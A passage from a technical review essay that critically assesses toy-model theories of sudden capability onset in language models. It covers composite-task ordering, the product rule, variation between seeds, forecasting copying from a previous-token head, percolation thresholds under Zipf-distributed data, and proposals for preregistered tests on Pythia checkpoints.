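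Liu and colleagues report 76 comparisons for the composite tasks. The composite appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of them, before one part in 19, and before both in 3, so the expected order failed in 29% of cases. They don't explain the number 76, which is twice the number of composites and far fewer than nine models would give. The expected order still held more often than chance would predict, since a composite would come last only a third of the time if it and its two parts appeared in random order.

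However, the count somewhat overstates how often the expected order held, because it includes ties and, presumably, composites that a model never learns. Twelve of the 38 composites end by spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on composites with reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. If those twelve account for 24 of the 76 comparisons, the expected order held in 30 of the remaining 52, or 58%.

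The way the tasks are built probably explains some of the exceptions. All three cases in which a composite came before both its parts involve finding a first letter. In the example given for the simple task, the model has to find the first letter of a whole sentence, whereas the composites use single words or short names. In another composite, the model has to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result. That is the first letter of the original word, so the model can answer without reversing anything. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they constructed the tasks and may not match how a model solves them.

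### Does success multiply?

The product rule is stricter than "parts first". A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either one, so no composite should ever reach a fixed accuracy threshold before one of its parts. This holds even if errors on the parts are correlated, because a model can't succeed at a task that needs two skills more often than it succeeds at either skill. Apart from noise in the scores, the 22 exceptions therefore show that the models did not need the parts in the form in which Liu and colleagues tested them. They are not evidence about whether success rates multiply.

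A direct test would compare a composite's accuracy with the product of its parts' accuracies at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their tasks aren't well suited to it because the simple capitalisation task uses single letters ("b" becomes "B"), while the composites capitalise whole words. Testing "run" to "RUNNING" would require measuring how often the model turns "run" into "running" and "running" into "RUNNING". If it did each correctly 90% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get the composite right 81% of the time. A much lower score would mean that chaining the steps is a separate skill, as it was for the transformers that Ramesh and colleagues trained on chains of functions.

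Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives indirect evidence. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it had answered correctly. They left out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar activations. Over 26 composite tasks, the average R² (here the squared correlation between predicted and actual accuracy curves) was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

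R² in this sense is high when a curve has the right shape, even if it lies too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks for the estimate, R² fell in seven of the nine models and rose slightly in the other two. But the average error grew in every model, and its mean across models rose from 11 to 24 percentage points. Simple tasks are therefore a fair guide to when a model improves at a composite task, but a poor guide to how good it is at that task. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that combining the parts adds difficulty, but it would also happen if the success rate on the composite were the product of the success rates on its parts. Their method can't distinguish these explanations, because it takes a weighted combination of similar tasks and never multiplies the parts together.

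The method also can't forecast when a skill will appear. It estimates performance on the left-out task at a checkpoint from the other tasks' scores at that same checkpoint, and it needs examples of the model already succeeding at the left-out task. It can still fill in a curve that nobody measured.

### What widely spaced checkpoints can show

Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, though 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to show whether a skill appeared suddenly. Induction heads formed within about 2.5 billion tokens in the models Olsson and colleagues examined, but a rise lasting 15 billion tokens could also fall entirely between two of Liu and colleagues' checkpoints and would look just as steep. This doesn't affect their main result, because they set out to measure the order in which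 skills appear, not how suddenly.

Average accuracy on a task can climb gradually over several checkpoints even if accuracy on each individual question jumps. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model can start to answer different prompts of the same task at different points in training, so they measured onset on one prompt at a time.

### Chance in finished models

Most plots of skill against model size show a single run per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 seeds of each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. It found that runs of the same size can split into a successful and an unsuccessful group. As size increased, the most common score jumped at one point, while the average score rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually.

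The split between successful and failed runs appeared abruptly. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, with fewer than two attention heads per layer. Some runs succeeded as soon as models reached that size, well before success became typical. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* thus separates the smallest size at which a skill is possible from the larger size at which a single training run would probably produce it. A toy model that predicts one threshold could be right about the smaller size and still look wrong on a plot with one run per size.

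The amount of relevant data had a similar effect on the half-billion-parameter language model whose last layers the researchers reset. When exam questions made up 5% of its further training, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around the guessing level or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run at 10%. These models had already learned to answer exam questions before the reset, so the experiment shows how reliably a damaged model recovers a skill, which may differ from how a new model acquires it.

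In a third task, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. The test used sentences on which the two rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%. With six layers, most reached 100%, but some scored 0%.

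Those failing runs had learned a different rule that fitted the training questions equally well, much as the image models in the strawberry experiment could learn that triangles are always red. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the other training sentences were of the kind that favours the correct one. Neither the percolation account nor the product rule allows for a run that learns a rival rule, since both treat a skill as something a model either has or doesn't have yet.

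### The same skill at different times

*Random Scaling* compares finished models that vary in size and training data, so it can't show when a skill appeared within a run. Baherwani and colleagues can see this because the Pythia models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. They count a capability as having appeared when the correct next token becomes the model's most probable one. They found the same seed-dependent jumps in the other three tasks they tried as in the repetition task, and larger models again jumped earlier on average.

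Baherwani and colleagues dated onsets using ordinary prompts, and their results resemble those from ordinary prompts in the image study, which also varied between runs. In that study, small blue circles became available at about the same step in all five runs only with exaggerated prompts and latent interventions. Baherwani and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether the underlying capability forms at the same time in every run.

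Their transplant of later attention patterns into the checkpoint before a jump comes closer to testing this. It recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready to use the right patterns. But the researchers transplanted patterns from the 16 heads with the largest individual effects on the same prompt they used to measure recovery, which biases the result upward. For the repetition task, the heads they chose for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random selections would, so the choice wasn't wholly specific to one prompt.

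The earlier checkpoint was only 2 billion tokens behind the later one. Repeating the transplant in progressively older checkpoints for every seed would show how long the rest of the network had been ready. If the image findings also hold for language models, the transplants should start working at about the same step in every run, even though ordinary prompts start working at different steps.

Variation between seeds is also a problem for explanations based only on the data. All runs of one Pythia size train on the same text, so a structure graph of that text would have the same links for every seed by the end of training. Yet at the smaller sizes, some runs learned to repeat a string of numbers and others never did. Connectivity could still be necessary, but something in the network must also determine when the skill appears.

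Baherwani and colleagues think that skills come late because the model has to search for the right attention patterns. They trained small transformers on rows of cells, where each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With longer rows, the model took much longer to make any progress, and with 512 cells it made none in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention scores towards the right cells, progress began after about 100 steps, however long the row was. On this view, a skill comes late if the model has to find a few relevant tokens among many. This doesn't fully explain the order, since copying needs such a search and still comes first in the ranking of Liu and colleagues. Skills that often help a model predict ordinary text probably have an advantage.

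They also tried to make skills appear earlier by training models with 160 million parameters on strings of brackets or rows of cells before any natural language. These models then learned to complete a repeated phrase earlier than models that started with text, but they didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists any sooner. The result is tentative because they used only four seeds. If it holds up, training on data unrelated to the content of the text can change when a language skill appears, and a percolation threshold calculated from the text alone would not account for that effect.

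### Forecasting a skill from one of its parts

An attention pattern that forms before a capability could serve as an early warning of it. To copy a repeated sequence, a model usually needs an induction head working with a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. Howe tested whether the appearance of the previous-token head predicts when copying will appear.

In public language models, the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy. OLMo had a clear previous-token head after 8 billion tokens of training, and its copying ability passed Howe's threshold at 12 billion. Its successor, OLMo-2, had one after 1 billion tokens and could copy by the next checkpoint Howe tested, at 21 billion, so the warning time could have been anything up to 20 billion tokens. In all five Pythia runs Howe examined, copying appeared between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

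Howe attributes this common date to the settings that the Pythia runs share. However, those two figures correspond to consecutive checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, so jumps anywhere between them would seem to have the same date. Howe also says that public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because there is only one run per configuration. But Baherwani and colleagues used ten public runs of each Pythia size they studied. The checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts of copying, but they might be close enough together for a skill that appears later, if researchers knew of a precursor for it.

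Howe trained two-layer transformers on an invented language with repeated passages. In 30 runs that differed only in seed, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and the runs reached the two events in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted the order of copying equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

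Howe turned this into an interval for each run and tested it on new runs. In the last three tests below, Howe fixed the rule before training the models.

| Test | Interval for the onset of copying | Runs inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same settings | About 300 steps wide, centred near 975 steps after the precursor | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the data | 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor | 10 of 10 |
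| New invented language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the precursor | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's date | 5 of 5 |

The first three results are strong for such small samples, because an interval of 300 steps is much narrower than the 1,750-step range of onsets in the original 30 runs. The last result is weaker because its rule is much less precise. Howe had found that halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and copying, so a fixed number of steps would no longer work. For a precursor at step 5,500, the replacement rule gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, which is almost as wide as the original range. Five runs are also too few to establish that the rule is reliable, because a rule that was right only 70% of the time would still be right in all five runs about one time in six.

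The number of false alarms, which Howe measured on the models built to be unable to copy, depends on the language. In the simple language without repetition, the previous-token head didn't form in any of ten runs, and the rule gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for something other than copying. The head formed in all ten runs, and the rule gave a false alarm in every one.

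A stricter rule, which also required the first small signs of copying, gave no false alarms in either language. In the harder language, it still gave its warning a median of 1,900 steps before the capability appeared. The suitable rule for each language gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked models, but with so few models, a true false-alarm rate as high as 9% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The interval tests used the simpler rule, so the stricter one, which would be needed for natural text, hasn't had the same blind tests.

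As Howe's ten false alarms illustrate, a model can have a previous-token head, which is one component of copying, for other reasons and never learn to copy. Forecasting a skill from its components therefore requires knowing all of them, or at least the slowest to develop. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Models can also lose skills, which the product rule assumes never happens. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

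### Looking for a percolation threshold in a large model

The percolation account has had the least testing on large models. The closest experiment concerns what happens inside a trained model as its prompt gets longer. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a square grid. They generated a list by moving at random between neighbouring words, then gave it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They scored the model's next-word predictions by the total probability it gave to neighbours of the current word.

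To see whether the model was representing the grid, they averaged its internal activations for each word i into a vector hᵢ and calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is small when neighbouring words have similar activations. As the prompt grew, E fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations came to look like the grid. E reached its minimum shortly before the score began to rise quickly. The score climbed slowly at first and then faster, and on larger grids the change of pace came later, following a power law.

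Park, Lee and colleagues suggest that this change of pace could be a percolation transition. They rely on a theorem about activations that minimize E without all becoming the same. If the graph consists of separate pieces, the main directions of variation in these activations show only which piece each word belongs to. A visible grid would then mean that the model had joined the pieces. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are small, and say that a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold.

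A more basic difficulty is that a random walk leaves a connected trail, because every step starts where the last one ended. The links that the prompt reveals therefore form a single cluster from the beginning, so there are no separate clusters to join. In another experiment the researchers arranged the words in a ring and showed random pairs of neighbours, which does produce separate clusters. But a ring has no threshold of the usual kind. Even with 90% of its links in place, the unbroken stretches are only about ten words long on average, whatever the size of the ring. Percolation could still describe the result if a link counts only once the model has absorbed it. The same change let percolation account for Ma's parity experiment, and it has the same drawback, which is that the prompt alone no longer determines when the threshold comes.

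A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so a model can make a valid prediction by finding an earlier appearance of the current word and repeating whatever followed it. Induction heads do this, and disabling the heads involved made performance substantially worse. This strategy depends on words being repeated and doesn't require a connected map. Park, Lee and colleagues had compared the model with simple memorising strategies that require a word to have appeared once or twice, and neither fitted the curve. A copying mechanism that becomes more confident with every repetition might fit better.

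Copying may not be the only mechanism. When Park, Lee and colleagues shifted a word's activations to another word's position along the two main directions, the model's top prediction on the ring was a neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the shift. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model walks from a mixture of two graphs and found both graphs in its activations at once, in separate directions. Changing those activations could push the model's predictions towards one graph, while control changes of the same size failed to. They conclude that the model both infers structure and copies. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often couldn't use such maps for other purposes.

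Lubana and colleagues made a claim about training, but in these experiments the model's parameters stay fixed while the prompt grows, so even a clear percolation threshold would provide little evidence about training. No published study appears to have used a percolation threshold to predict when a large language model would gain a capability during pre-training. Researchers could try this by mixing sentences from an artificial language into ordinary training text. They would then know how many links had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint, and they could vary the number of properties to test whether the onset scales with the square root of that number.

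## Which assumptions must hold for the toy predictions to carry over to large models?

To forecast a large language model's capabilities from a percolation threshold, one has to assume at least five things:

1. Researchers can name the structure behind the capability before training starts.
2. The training data sample the links of that structure roughly evenly.
3. The model makes use of indirect links.
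4. The onset of one capability stays visible among thousands of others.
5. A result about training time also holds for model size.

The multiplicative account can be applied without links, but only with a list of the component skills, which is just as hard to draw up in advance.

### Naming the structure in advance

Lubana and colleagues built their artificial language, so they knew its structure. For multi-step arithmetic, researchers have to decide what the parts are. The obvious choice is the method taught at school, in which each digit of the answer depends on a carry from the digit to its right. A model that learned this method would master the units digit first.

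In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the units, the opposite of the order taught in school. They kept to this order even when they had to write the units digit first, which should have favoured the school method. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, they learned from both ends of the answer.

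The statistics of the sums explain the order in which the model learns the digits in addition. The units digit of one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the total, because the other three numbers can shift it to any value. The hundreds digit of one number does help predict the thousands digit of the total, since larger numbers make larger sums. The lower digits become useful only once the model can partly predict the carries. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. Most error rates on the lower digits then stayed near the 90% expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

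Addition therefore has a structure that controls the order of learning, but it runs opposite to the textbook one. One could have worked it out beforehand, because the proof uses only how the sums are generated. Zhao and colleagues, however, looked for it only after seeing the order, and they had to know that carries were the relevant hidden quantity. Nobody has a list of such quantities for ordinary text. Even the right structure may not determine how steep the onset is, because writing the same answers backwards made the transitions sharper.

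### When a few items hold most of the links

In the artificial language, every available pair of entity and property is equally likely to appear, whereas word frequencies in ordinary text are very uneven. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) gives Zipf's law in a form where the frequency of the item with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. All items are equally common when α is 0, but for words α is close to 1.

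An appendix by Lubana and colleagues gives a threshold that allows for uneven links. Start from a network of all the links that could appear, and keep each with probability p. A giant component forms at

p_c = √( ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂) )

where k is a node's number of links and ⟨ ⟩₁ and ⟨ ⟩₂ are averages over entities and over properties. The ratio ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average number of further links at a node reached by following a link. A few heavily connected nodes make this ratio very large, because most links lead to them, and the threshold falls accordingly.

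Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin (2002), in *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks*, worked out how percolation behaves in networks with one kind of node, where the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−λ). The smaller λ is, the more unevenly links are spread across nodes.

| λ | Threshold in a very large network | Size of the giant component just above it |
|---|---|---|
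| Above 4 | Above zero | Proportional to the distance from the threshold |
| 3 to 4 | Above zero | Proportional to that distance to the power 1/(λ − 3), so it starts flatter |
| 2 to 3 | Zero | Proportional to the share of links kept, to the power 1/(3 − λ) |

For λ = 2.5, their formulas give a threshold of about 11% in a network of 1,000 nodes, 1% in a network of a million and 0.1% in a network of a billion. In an infinite network there is no disconnected phase, and the giant component grows from zero as the square of the share of links kept. Cirigliano, Timár and Castellano (2024), in *Scaling and universality for percolation in random networks*, point out that this power is one higher if nodes are removed instead of links.

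If an item's number of links is proportional to its frequency, Zipf's law with exponent α corresponds to λ = 1 + 1/α. For words, α is near 1, so λ would be near 2 and the links would be very unevenly distributed. The threshold stays above zero in large networks only if α is below one half.

The same reasoning applies to one class of the artificial language, with E = 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Suppose each descriptive sentence picks an entity at random and property j with probability wⱼ. The giant component then appears after about √(E/Σwⱼ²) sentences. The figures below come from this formula and from solving for the component's size, and they don't appear in any of these papers.

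| Descriptive sentences needed for | Equally common properties | Zipf's law with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The percolation threshold | 400 | 60 |
| Linking 10% of valid pairs | 520 | 400 |
| Linking 50% | 1,250 | 3,900 |
| Linking 90% | 4,100 | 18,500 |

With uneven frequencies, the giant component appears much earlier but grows far more slowly. Going from 10% to 90% of pairs takes 8 times as many sentences in the even case and about 46 times as many in the uneven one. Counting common pairs more heavily, as a test drawn from ordinary text would, doesn't restore the sharp rise. The square-root rule also no longer holds. A hundredfold increase in the number of properties raises the threshold tenfold in the even case, but only by a factor of 1.6 under Zipf's law.

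An early percolation threshold does not necessarily mean an early capability, because very common words are poor evidence about what belongs together. "Big" can describe both lawyers and telephones, so it would join their clusters, just as a sentence about a walking telephone would. One could leave out the most common words, but the predicted onset would then depend on the cutoff.

### Does the model follow indirect links?

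Percolation shows which pairs a model could infer by following chains of links, but not whether a transformer does so after seeing the links one at a time. Several experiments have addressed that question.

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes, each labelled by whether a path of one-way links leads from the first node to the second. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, the models classified unseen pairs almost perfectly. The grid is a favourable case because a model can give each node two coordinates and compare them. On 100 nodes split into ten separate chains, accuracy was only around 80%. Making the model wider, from 32 to 1,024 numbers per node, helped on the grid but not on the chains. Longer chains helped, and accuracy approached 100% with 200 or more nodes.

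The trouble with chains may not extend to the artificial language, even though its ten entity classes are also separate pieces, because the amount of training data differed greatly between the conditions. Roy and Saparov held out 40 connected pairs for testing. Ten chains of five nodes have 100 connected pairs, so this removed 40% of the positive examples. Ten chains of 80 nodes have 31,600 connected pairs, and the grid of 100 nodes has 2,925. Roy and Saparov attribute the improvement on larger graphs to the extra data. By their description of the test set, a model that always answered "no" would score about 67%, so the 60% they report for the smallest chains shows no useful learning.

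These models also had a much easier task than percolation requires. Their training data included most of the indirect connections, labelled as such, so they only had to infer the rest. In the artificial language, no sentence shows that an unseen pair is valid.

For facts that a model has to chain together, the kind of practice matters. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a transformer from scratch on invented facts, each of which leads from one entity to another by a named relation. Two-step questions asked for the result of following two relations in a row, without writing down the entity in between. Some facts appeared both alone and inside two-step training questions (call these practised facts), while others appeared only alone. The model went through three stages:

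- It memorised its training facts and questions.
- It answered new two-step questions made of two practised facts. Training on two-step questions alone was enough for this, though adding the single facts made it happen much sooner.
- It answered questions whose first step was a fact it had seen only alone, provided the second step was a practised fact. This took considerably longer.

The model never learned to use a fact as the second step if it had seen that fact only on its own. Ye, Yao and colleagues then removed some facts from the second step of every training question but left them in the first step. The model failed on questions that needed those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. It learned to use facts in the second step sooner when they appeared there more often.

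Forecasts that simply count links have a serious problem, because two datasets can contain the same facts, and therefore the same structure graph, yet support different inferences when the facts play different roles in the training questions. Reading the model's activations would not have solved the problem either. During the memorisation stage, Ye, Yao and colleagues could decode the correct intermediate entity 92% of the time for practised facts, although the model could not yet answer new two-step questions.

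*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) let the model write out its steps. The training texts contained short fragments of longer chains, such as A = 100, B = 101, mixed with irrelevant letters. At test time the model had to produce a whole chain. Without examples in the prompt, it computed individual values correctly but almost never listed the right letters in the right order. This failure is partly an artefact, since a model that imitated its training texts would insert irrelevant letters. One worked example of a complete chain raised accuracy sharply, although no complete chain had appeared in training. With examples, success rose steeply once the training fragments were at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain. This ratio is a different control variable from the number of links, because even two-letter fragments can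 show every direct link.

Natural text may give models too little practice at multi-step reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that Abramov and colleagues (2025) found ordinary text too poorly connected to trigger the move from memorising to two-step reasoning. They could trigger it by adding artificial statements of inferred facts. The survey also cites Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that the data needed for reasoning without written steps grows exponentially with the number of steps, although ordering the training examples suitably reduces the amount needed. Models are therefore least likely to follow long chains, which account for many of the connections near the percolation threshold.

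### Finding one onset among thousands

Lubana and colleagues noticed that even with only three tasks in the artificial language, the total loss fell more smoothly than the losses on single tasks. They attributed this to averaging. A large model's total loss combines far more skills.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined the effect in more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. It typically stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted each curve with an S-shape and called its midpoint τ the token's learning time. The rate at which the total loss falls is then approximately

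L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

where a is the position on the training axis, p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the average shape of a single drop. Many tokens have early learning times and progressively fewer have later ones, roughly following a power law. Adding up all these separate drops gives a smooth total.

An S-curve can also fit a gradual decline, so a good fit alone doesn't prove that a token was learned suddenly. Still, the learning times seem to be real properties of the data. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen interval, validation loss fell 11% faster. In the example tokens they show, the drops also came at similar times in three runs with different seeds. In contrast, the onset of the capabilities that Baherwani and colleagues tracked in Pythia varied with the seed. Perhaps most tokens depend on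 common patterns that every run learns at about the same time, while a capability that needs a particular attention pattern can't appear until that pattern forms, which happens at different times in different runs.

A smooth total loss is therefore no evidence against sudden onset. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about theories in which models learn skills as discrete units. But it does mean that forecasters can't rely on seeing a jump in the total loss. They need a separate, narrow test for each capability, because a broad benchmark also averages over its questions. To write such a test, they have to know which questions depend on the same structure.

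### From training time to model size

The toy experiments mostly vary training time, but many of the best-known sudden capabilities appear as model size increases. If small and large models train on the same text, they are exposed to the same links, so percolation in the data can't explain why only the large ones succeed.

The percolation account could be extended by assuming that larger models need fewer sightings to learn a link. This could make the predicted onset much earlier. In the earlier estimate for the artificial language, reducing the required sightings from four to one moves the onset from step 7,300 to step 130. But someone would have to measure the required number at each model size, and the theory doesn't predict how it changes.

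Wang and colleagues provide some support for treating training steps, amount of data and model size alike. Their formula reproduced the fall in loss along all three, including in a set of 50 runs that varied the data from 1 to 35 billion tokens. However, we can't infer from curves of the same form how many training steps a doubling of model size is equivalent to, or whether that number is the same for every skill. It clearly isn't for Roy and Saparov's chains, where a larger graph with more training pairs helped but a wider model didn't. In Yin and Wang's experiments, size acted more like a minimum requirement, since models needed at least two layers and two attention heads to join fragments at all.

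### Are these phenomena worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar cite grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis to support their doubts about explaining edge cases. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. Ordinary safeguards against overfitting usually remove the effect, and it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a small one that would train just as well alone. The evidence for this is good, but finding the small network normally requires training the large one first, so the discovery has saved little computation.

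Jeffares and van der Schaar use a deliberately absurd theory to show that a theory can match a learning curve very well and still be worthless. They rounded a network's parameters to whole numbers and counted the primes. Averaged over ten seeds, the count closely followed test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. Networks start with parameters near zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so the count rises as the parameters grow. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that a theory has to predict something outside the setting in which it was developed.

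The charge of irrelevance applies less to sudden onset than to their three cases, because induction heads and seed-dependent jumps appear in ordinary language models. Even grokking may be less confined to toy models than they suggest. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports a local form of it in OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, where generalisation came well after memorisation and at different times for different groups of data. But the demand for predictions elsewhere applies fully to the percolation account, which has correctly predicted the direction and rough size of a delay in only one family of artificial languages.

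The strongest case for toy models is that they suggest which quantities to vary, though Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that small experiments are cheap enough for almost anyone to run. Without toy models, few people would think to count how often a fact appears as the second step of an inference, or to compare the length of training fragments with the length of the chains in the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a solvable model of learning from examples in a prompt, which also shows how such quantities must grow together. If the dimension of the problem doubles, the prompt length and the number of distinct training tasks must double and the number of training prompts must quadruple to keep the behaviour the same. The model can handle new tasks if it trains on enough distinct ones, but with too few it memorises them.

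### A test that could fail

Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for predictable onsets in the public Pythia checkpoints, starting with capabilities that require a model to acquire facts and combine them. Two-step factual questions would suit this because researchers could search the training text for the relevant facts. Before seeing any scores, the researchers would publish what counts as a link, how many times the model must see it, which roles the facts must play and the interval in which they expect the onset. They could fit the free constants on one group of relations and test the predictions on another. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend this kind of preregistration. Researchers could also compare several seeds per model size to check whether the predicted interval is narrower than the ordinary variation between runs.

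A correct forecast would not show that connectivity was the cause, because text with more links usually also has more examples of every word. Separating the two requires a new training run. Researchers could again mix sentences from an artificial language into ordinary text, but divide each entity class into groups and, until a chosen step, hold back every sentence that links one group to another. A control run would hold back the same number of within-group sentences, containing the same words, and both runs would have trained on identical data by the end.

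If percolation determines when the capability appears, the model should start to accept unseen pairs from different groups only after the bridging sentences are introduced, and introducing them earlier or later should shift the onset by about the same amount in every seed. The control run should show no such shift. If the onset instead came long after the bridging sentences, at a step that varied widely between seeds, most of the delay would come from the time the network takes to learn to use the links. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would then show whether larger networks learn this faster.
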